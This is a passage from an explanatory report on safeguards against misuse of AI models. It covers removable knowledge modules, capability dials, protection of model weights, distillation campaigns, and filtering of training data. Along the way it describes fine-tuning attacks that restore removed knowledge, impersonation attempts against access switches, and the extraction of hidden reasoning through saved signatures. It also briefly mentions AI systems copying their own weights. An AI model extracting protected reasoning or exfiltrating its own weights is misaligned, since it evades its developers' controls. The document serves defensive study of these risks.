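The attack used only about 1.3% as much text on each subject as the baseline model was trained on. Unlearning failed even against this weak attack, which suggests that it had mainly suppressed the knowledge. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with far more data to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

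The close match with adapters makes GRAM look less special, since adapters are already a common tool. The two methods differed more when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, but switching on all four adapters lowered performance in every category. Each module can be on or off, so one GRAM model with four modules has 16 profiles, and one with ten would have 1,024.

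This result is encouraging because GRAM had never been trained with all its modules on at once. But the main comparisons cover only six of the 16 profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. A provider would want to test the other ten before selling them.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM needs labels that identify which training texts are about virology. People can't read and label trillions of tokens, and automatic labeling makes mistakes. To test GRAM with missing labels, Roland and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half of the data.

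Data filtering did badly in this test because it removes only the papers labeled as virology, and the model still learned from the unlabeled ones. The filtered model's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.85, the same as the adapters'. With all its modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects and lost only a little on general text (0.96, against 0.99 for the other two methods).

A likely explanation is what researchers call absorption. Training on labeled papers first specializes the virology module in its subject. When the model later trains on an unlabeled virology paper, all the modules are on, and the virology module already contributes much of the prediction. Most of what the model learns from the paper therefore goes into that module, which the provider can remove. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this mechanism directly.

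Absorption also appeared in a forerunner of GRAM that confines one subject to a single removable part of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, which they had labeled with an imperfect classifier. Their model forgot more biology than a filtered model that was equally good at other subjects. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million for a model treated with an unlearning method. The technique slowed general learning by about 6%.

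For a large developer, this may be the best argument for GRAM, because nobody can label a web-sized dataset perfectly. However, Roland and colleagues removed labels regardless of content, and real labeling mistakes cluster. For example, a classifier may repeatedly miss dangerous papers that describe a method without naming the pathogen. If no labeled example resembles those papers, the module may not absorb their content. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question.

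### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A technique that works on small models may fail on large ones. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. At each size they compared GRAM with adapters and with one filtered model, using only the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects.

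GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. With both methods, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, while performance on general text stayed near the baseline. Roland and colleagues think this is because a small model mostly learns general language, which helps it with any subject. A larger model also learns facts specific to virology or nuclear physics, which a model that never read about the subject can't learn from general text.

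The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, so these results don't show that a larger model with its modules off is safer than a smaller one. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Whether a model can help someone make a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a very large model with its virology module off could be more dangerous than a small one with the module on.

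Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the test got easier to pass as models grew. The attacker always had about half a million tokens for each subject, which was roughly 22% of the smallest baseline's training data on that subject and only 0.2% of the largest's. A real attacker would probably collect more data for a larger model.

The evidence is most limited for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did suspiciously well on virology, the subject it kept. They traced this to changing how they combined gradients from different batches without also adjusting how often the model saw restricted text. They expect a corrected run to score about the same as filtering.

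### Keeping the switch out of the user's reach

The provider's servers, rather than the model, have to control which modules are active, using the account's verified permissions and ignoring anything the prompt says about the user. Otherwise, an attacker could gain access by claiming to be a virologist.

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built such a switch for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters. In this type of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Huang and Singh added 32 private experts and trained them on tasks that involve using software tools. For each request, the system checks the user's authorization before the router selects experts. If the user is unauthorized, or the authorization is missing or garbled, the request can reach only the original experts.

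They tested the switch in 64 scenarios. In some, the user impersonated an administrator. In others, the server processed authorized and unauthorized requests together, or could have reused one user's stored calculations for another. The system should have denied access in 96 events, and no private expert ran in any of them. When they put an ordinary adapter behind a similar switch, parts of it still ran 1,225 times with access denied. That was only 0.04% of the number of runs with access allowed, but it shows why a provider should check what runs on its servers.

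The switch reliably withheld an improvement in tool use from unauthorized users, but not the ability itself, because the original Qwen model could already use tools and Huang and Singh left it unchanged. On one test, the private experts raised the share of correct tool use from 50.7% to 72.0%, while on another they made almost no difference. To withhold dangerous knowledge, a provider would also need a method like GRAM to keep that knowledge out of the part of the model that everyone uses.

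### Dials inside a finished model

A provider has to build GRAM's modules into a model from the start. Another approach adapts a finished model so that parts of it can run at reduced strength.

Least privilege is an old security rule that a user should get only the access a task requires. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the calculations inside a language model. In the paper's system, one component checks a request for signs of risk or difficulty, another sets a privilege level, and a third limits the model to that level.

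The limit works on the large grids of numbers, called matrices, that make up a model's layers. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order:

W(g) = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + piece g

At level g, the model uses only the first g pieces, so each level keeps every calculation available at the levels below it. Cutting pieces from a finished model would ruin its performance, so the model is first fine-tuned to work at every level.

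In a model with about a billion parameters, lowering the capability level reduced performance on hard puzzles before easy ones. In a model with half a billion parameters, lowering the level of selected parts of the network reduced scores in chemistry alone or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. Rauba and colleagues warn that a user might still recover a suppressed ability through clever prompts or fine-tuning.

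In September 2026, Patrikas Vanagas, one of the researchers on that project, extended it to many users with different permissions. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, call this capability-gated deployment. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 84 dials with ten levels each. A profile is one setting of all 84 dials, so there are 10⁸⁴ possible profiles. That is too many to test, so a search program looks for a profile that lowers the model's score on one subject without lowering its scores on others.

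Adapting the model and finding the profiles took about 45 GPU-hours, much less than training from scratch would take.

### Combining restrictions and pooling answers

A provider with many users needs to know what happens when restrictions combine and when users cooperate. Vanagas and colleagues answer both questions with simple operations on the dial settings.

Suppose a model has two dials, each with levels from 0 to 9. Ana's profile is (3, 9), so her first dial is low and her second is fully open. Ben's profile is (9, 4). To give a third user both users' restrictions, the provider takes the lower level on each dial, which gives (3, 4). Vanagas and colleagues call this the meet of the two profiles.

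If Ana and Ben share their answers, they can send each question to whichever of them has the better model for it, so testing each profile separately doesn't show that the pair is safe. To be cautious, the provider should assume that together they have the join of their profiles, which takes the higher level on each dial. Here the join is (9, 9), the unrestricted model. They may have less than that, because neither of them can run the model with both dials open, but (9, 9) is the lowest setting that includes everything either of them has.

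In the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Vanagas and colleagues made one profile each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and combined them in four ways. Three of the four combinations produced the unrestricted model, because the profiles had lowered different dials. GRAM has a simpler form of the same weakness, since a user with the virology module and a user with the cybersecurity module together have access to both subjects. One person with two accounts can do the same.

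Vanagas and colleagues ask the provider to list the groups that might collude and to test each group's join. That works if the provider has reason to keep certain customers apart. It can't stop a vetted virologist from passing answers to an outsider, because the pair's combined access is the same as the virologist's alone. In that case, the provider must rely on vetting and monitoring.

Vanagas and colleagues proved that combining restrictions on a single user is secure if lowering a dial never improves the model's answers on a restricted subject. Their tests showed that this assumption doesn't always hold. Lowering one dial raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 percentage points. But on questions they had set aside for a final test, combining profiles never weakened suppression by more than 2.4 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

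The model's usefulness isn't protected in the same way, because restrictions that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a question 10 points above the best wrong answer, and each of two restrictions cuts that lead by 6. With either restriction the right answer still leads by 4, but with both it trails by 2 and the model gets the question wrong. Something similar happened when Vanagas and colleagues repeated the work on SmolLM2-1.7B. No single profile changed the score on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A provider therefore has to test the combinations it plans to use.

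### The tests on held-out questions

Vanagas and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They searched for profiles with half of the questions and kept the other half for the final test. Their fluency budget allowed a profile to raise the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text) by at most 10%.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Each profile targets one subject, and the drops are in percentage points.

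| Target | Drop on search questions | Drop on held-out questions | Unrestricted score above guessing, held-out questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (the score rose) | 16.6 | 12% |

The search found no cybersecurity profile within the fluency budget. The profile in the table slightly exceeds the budget and still failed to suppress cybersecurity on the held-out questions. This doesn't prove that cybersecurity knowledge is inseparable from the rest, because the unrestricted model answered only 43.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, which left less room for its score to fall. When Vanagas and colleagues looked only at questions it had answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as hard to suppress as biology, while chemistry was unusually easy.

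The other two profiles stayed within the budget but did little. The biology profile removed 3.8 of the 40.1 points by which the model beat guessing, leaving more than 90% of its advantage. The effect wasn't very selective either, since the cybersecurity profile lowered biology scores on the held-out questions by the same 3.8 points. These effects are too weak for a provider to rely on against misuse.

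Several other findings did not replicate on the held-out questions. Combined restrictions often seemed to weaken each other on the search half, where they suppressed less than expected in 102 of 180 comparisons, but this happened in only 35 on the held-out half. Vanagas and colleagues also hoped to detect masking, in which a model still has the answer internally but doesn't give it. They predicted that masked knowledge would tend to come back when they combined profiles. The correlation was a strong 0.88 on the search half but −0.39 on the held-out half, where it could easily have been due to chance.

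This happens because a search that tries thousands of settings will find some that do well by luck on the questions it uses. Vanagas and colleagues rightly set aside half of the questions and reported what failed. A provider that tested a profile on the same questions it had used to choose it could easily believe it had removed twice as much as it had.

### Knowledge that doesn't stay in its module

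Even a perfect switch can't separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary science when the two overlap. Helping with vaccines requires knowledge of how viruses enter cells, and so does making a virus more infectious. The developer can either put that knowledge in the virology module, which takes it away from medical users without the module, or leave it in the core, where everyone has it.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used a method similar to GRAM to train a small, billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. They gave each of about 6 million articles its own combination of removable neurons. When they switched off an article's neurons, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in that article but kept facts that other articles also contained. This suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but a dangerous fact that appears in fifty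 general sources would probably survive.

A capable model might also work out what it never learned, or read it in documents the user supplies. A reader of an online post about GRAM asked whether the method would still be useful in that case. Roland and colleagues replied that an attacker who had to feed a model large amounts of virology material would need more computing power, and that the company serving the model could notice it. This answer is fair for a served model but much less reassuring for an open-weight one.

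Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives later training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and then to solve problems by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. If those later examples involve virology, they could teach the core some of what the developer had confined to the module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) suggests that routing might still work at this stage. When its system detects an unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning, it updates only a removable part of the model. The experiments included an 8-billion-parameter model, but they tested unwanted behaviors rather than dangerous knowledge, which may be harder to confine.

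The GRAM results also measure how well models predict text, not whether a model with a module turned off could help someone carry out a laboratory procedure or attack a network. Roland and colleagues have tested the method only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, which are smaller than leading models.

None of these designs protects a model from someone who has all of its weights. Someone with a complete GRAM model can switch on the virology module by changing one setting, and someone with a capability-gated model can turn the dials back up. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to users who can only send requests. A developer that wants to publish a GRAM model can delete the dangerous modules first, so downloaders have to train the ability back in. It could also publish several tiers in one file, as *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes, but it would need a secret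 key or something similar to keep the higher tiers locked.

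## Preventing theft and copying of a served model

A provider can vet its users, screen their requests and switch off parts of the model only while the model runs on the provider's servers. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls, because they effectively have an open-weight model.

The theft could do more damage than a planned release, because the developer never prepared the model for publication. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it retrained the model for harmful tasks to see how dangerous it could become. A company that expects to keep its weights private may skip that test, and may leave dangerous knowledge in the model because it relies on filters outside the model. A thief who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber would also have less work to do, because OpenAI had already trained it to refuse less.

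A thief still needs enough computing power to run a stolen model, so a government could probably make better use of a very large model than a lone criminal could. But if the thief posts the model file online, anyone can download it.

### Making the weights hard to reach

Protecting a model's weights starts with keeping few copies of them. A company may have copies on its training computers, on servers in several countries, with cloud partners and in backups, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. A company with customers around the world can't follow this advice completely, because it needs copies near them.

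The next step is to limit who can access those copies. Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, so the company can apply structured access internally by giving these employees an interface to the model instead of the file.

The few people who handle the model's weights file should need a colleague's approval to copy or move it. Suppose 50 people have this access, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. Without the approval rule, one such person is enough for a theft, and the chance of having at least one in a given year is about 4.9%. With the rule, a theft would take two, and the chance of that many is about 0.12%. The actual benefit is smaller, since one attacker may compromise several accounts in the same way, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

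Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls the server could copy them from memory. Some newer processors keep the data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of the hardware, a technique called confidential computing. The company's key system releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that it is genuine and running approved software. A server administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

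Confidential computing is particularly useful when a cloud partner owns the servers. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around its hardware protections, especially for attackers with physical access to the machines. Guards and cameras make that access harder to get in a provider's data center than on a customer's premises.

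### Capping outgoing data

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. This works because weights are very large and the model's answers are small. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, but would need about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. A security team could easily miss a 33-minute theft while it was happening, but would have a reasonable chance of stopping one that took 23 days.

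The lower limit still leaves enough bandwidth to serve text to customers. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so 1 megabyte per second can carry about 250,000 tokens per second. Images and video need far more bandwidth, so a company that serves them from the same computers would have to set a higher limit.

A patient thief can still get around the cap by hiding the weights in ordinary traffic. The thief can also shrink the file first by rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, which cuts it to 500 gigabytes and the sending time to less than six days. The rounded model is usually somewhat worse but still usable. If ten sites each have a copy and a separate cap, a thief with access to all ten could take a tenth of the original file from each in about 2.3 days.

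A cap on network traffic cannot stop someone from carrying out a disk, and an administrator who can raise the limit can defeat it. It also does not protect small secrets. An attacker could send out a 10-megabyte folder of training code in ten seconds, and that code might be nearly as valuable to a rival laboratory as the weights.

### Security levels

The RAND report remains the usual reference for how secure a company's weights are. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each. It also sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

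| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Companies don't usually publish their security level. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If this one person's guess is roughly right, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal a leading model.

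Public commitments are consistent with that estimate. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, it announced two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It aimed these measures mainly at attackers without a state's resources and did not promise to stop the most capable governments.

SL5 is still mostly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for AI data centers, and is meant to keep researchers productive. According to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at AI companies want better protection but try not to delay development. A company that makes every experiment wait for two signatures may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. The post also lists AI systems that copy their own weights as a threat, so a company has to limit what both its employees and its models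 can access.

### Copying abilities through the answers

In distillation, the copier sends a model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains a new model to predict those answers token by token. Answers that show their reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can also learn how to work through a problem. The copier can also have the original model grade the new model's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

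A cap on outgoing data can't stop someone from copying a model through its answers. If each answer in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had 2,000 tokens of four bytes each, the total would be about 1.2 terabytes, comparable to the size of the weights in the example above. Spread over three months, that is only about 0.15 megabytes per second, and all of it would look like ordinary answers to users.

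Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaking its terms and regional restrictions to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for under 1%, but its prompts included requests for Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer.

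In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude. The letter cited 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic published larger counts in a threat report covering seven companies.

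| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
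| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors |

The counts cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They may also include more than training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Some of these exchanges later became training data, but others may only have been used to answer customers.

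### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic based its attribution of the February campaigns on internet addresses, payment patterns and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence would be persuasive if confirmed, but outsiders can't examine the records.

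Other American companies have described similar attacks. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Lawfare cites a Google case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. These accounts add to the evidence that large-scale copying happens, though all three companies compete with the ones they accuse.

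In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies may have evidence that US AI companies lack, but errors in the advisory make its details hard to rely on. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although both came out later. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and retrain.

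*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

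Xia's dates leave out the first few days Fable was on sale in June, before Anthropic withdrew it. Even five weeks would be too little time to build most of K3 from Fable's answers. But a developer could collect answers and use them for a last round of fine-tuning in that time, and Xia's joke doesn't rule that out. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for the claim. The September advisory repeated the claim.

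China's Ministry of Commerce denied the July allegations and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that after the September advisory, the ministry called the charges groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry's defense of distillation as a technique is fair, but it doesn't rebut the allegation about fake accounts and stolen cards.

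Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies three months later.

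### Finding accounts that work together

A single distillation prompt can look innocent. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, a request many honest users might also make. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic therefore looks for shared payment methods, synchronized timing and repetitive prompts, and tries to trace the accounts to one organization so that it can ban them together.

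Request volume is a weaker clue to copying than it seems. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a programmer running a few coding agents could easily exceed. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 requests a day, the campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts. One reseller network already managed more than 20,000 at once, so such a limit would probably hurt honest programmers more than Alibaba.

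Bans also have a limited effect when accounts are easy to replace. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who don't. This makes accounts harder to replace, but honest users may also have to submit a passport because they are traveling or share an internet connection with a reseller.

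Identifying who is copying a model can also expose the private data of people who did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, the conversations that Chinese companies sent to Claude contained their customers' names, email addresses and working passwords. Those customers thought they were using a different model and had no chance to object to Anthropic seeing their data.

The three US agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. This could work well against distillers that don't check their data, though the agencies say some already test for altered answers. A mistaken suspicion could do serious harm, because a hospital that receives slightly worse answers may use them without noticing, whereas a wrongly blocked user would know and could complain. A company should therefore be much surer that a user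 is distilling its model before altering answers than before asking for identification.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic gives users only a summary, which is less useful for training a copy of the model. Claude still needs the full reasoning when a conversation continues, so the API also returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to retrieve it.

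Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited this by saving the signature, opening a new session, and getting Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a restriction it calls preserved thinking. New API accounts cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation, because attackers often made such changes to get Claude to reveal that reasoning. Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or correct a mistake, and those with new accounts now have less freedom to do so. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for all customers to find out why the model made an error, since they see only a summary.

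### Limiting regions and resellers

Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI blocks direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership buy its services elsewhere. In July, *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed selling to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export rules allowed these sales, though OpenAI's and Google's newest models were off limits. A laboratory that Anthropic turns away may therefore be able to buy another company's model legally.

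Resellers further weaken regional limits. In China, services known as "transfer stations" sell access to Claude through stolen keys or accounts opened with false identities. Some also save and sell their users' conversations, so a laboratory can buy Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. Closing these services protects the people whose keys they stole, but it also cuts off students and programmers in China who have no other way to use Claude and no plan to copy it.

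In an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation. But if what he said about Kimi K3 three months later was right, copying still worked well enough then to help produce a model close to the American frontier.

### What a distilled model inherits

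The classifiers on a provider's servers don't transfer through distillation, because the copier collects the model's answers rather than the software that checks them. Refusals could transfer, since a model trained on many refusals will tend to decline similar requests. But a copier can delete the refusals from its data, and has good reason to if it wants a helpful model. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards are lost in distillation, which is plausible, although the copier can add its own.

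Anthropic reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities from mostly unrelated exchanges. This is probably because distillation improves the model's general reasoning. Its original training may already have included a lot of virology, and training on Claude's answers may then teach it to use that knowledge. Anthropic gave no figures, and the result supports its case for stricter rules on its competitors. Independent researchers could test the claim by training an open-weight model on another model's answers to mostly unrelated questions and measuring its dangerous abilities before and after.

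Even if the finding holds, classifiers that block dangerous answers can make a specialized skill harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the cyber safeguards degraded the outputs it collected. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

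## Removing dangerous knowledge before weights are published

A company that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal. Before publishing, it can try to ensure that the model lacks the most dangerous knowledge and that restoring that knowledge takes a lot of work.

### What the protection has to withstand

Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it every evening for a year. If an attempt ruins the model, they can start again from the original file.

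The developer, by contrast, acts only once. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can't win by training its defense for longer, because attackers decide how long to train after they have the weights.

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so researchers measure how much is needed, usually by counting steps (small updates to the weights). Step counts can make a defense look stronger than it is, because anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. Getting suitable training data may be harder than running more steps.

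The attacker's work also depends on whether the model has already learned the dangerous information. An attacker only has to change the model's behavior if it merely refuses to discuss a virus, but has to teach the model about the virus if it never learned about it.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, the developer scores every document for relevance to the dangerous subject, discards those above a threshold, and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Mistakes are expensive to fix because the developer may not discover what the filter missed until training is over.

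*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering training data works against someone who has the weights. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each, and removed material related to biological threats from the data for some of them.

*Deep Ignorance* filtered dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data in two stages, because having an AI model read every document would have cost too much. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that took part. Roughly nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and selected which to discard. The filtering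 used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more blocked terms. This removed 8.4% of the main dataset, including a lot of harmless text, but they preferred that to missing something dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model can beat random guessing on it without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right instead of 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance on it.

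Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, or knowledge of high-school and college biology. But this comparison excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with the knowledge the filtering was meant to remove. A medical student might therefore find the filtered models less knowledgeable in ways the study did not measure.

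The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject by fine-tuning each one on up to 305 million tokens of text about it, in 10,000 steps. They report that the models substantially resisted even the largest of these attacks, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. The largest attack was still small, using about 0.055% as much text as the original training.

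Anthropic's study had less impressive results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant loss on other subjects. The unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

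Their comparison of filters is more useful, because it shows that a developer can't rely on a filter's test scores and has to train a model to see whether the filter works. They tested several classifiers on AI-written documents, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a much smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained without any filter. The small classifier worked better alone, perhaps because real web pages differ from the AI-written documents.

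Filtering has also failed in a widely used model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to a company document quoted by Fortune (2025). Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's later tests found this filtering ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about it.

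### Removing words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents is crude, since a dangerous passage can appear in an otherwise harmless article. Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical words in a document but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced those words, so the model never saw them.

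In the largest model tested, which had 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the words worked far better than discarding documents. The model trained with the words replaced predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when documents were discarded. It also scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects.

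Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than their unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. That worry seems more justified for attitudes than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, and suggest that a model must have learned a laboratory method to describe it but needs no specialist knowledge to be rude.

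Filtering also seems to work better on a whole field than on a small part of one. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that removing an entire scientific domain can give lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. This is a problem for a developer who wants a model to keep its knowledge of vaccine research and lose only its knowledge of the most dangerous experiments. One solution, used in GRAM, is to confine knowledge of the subject to a removable part of the network and delete that part before publication.

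### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

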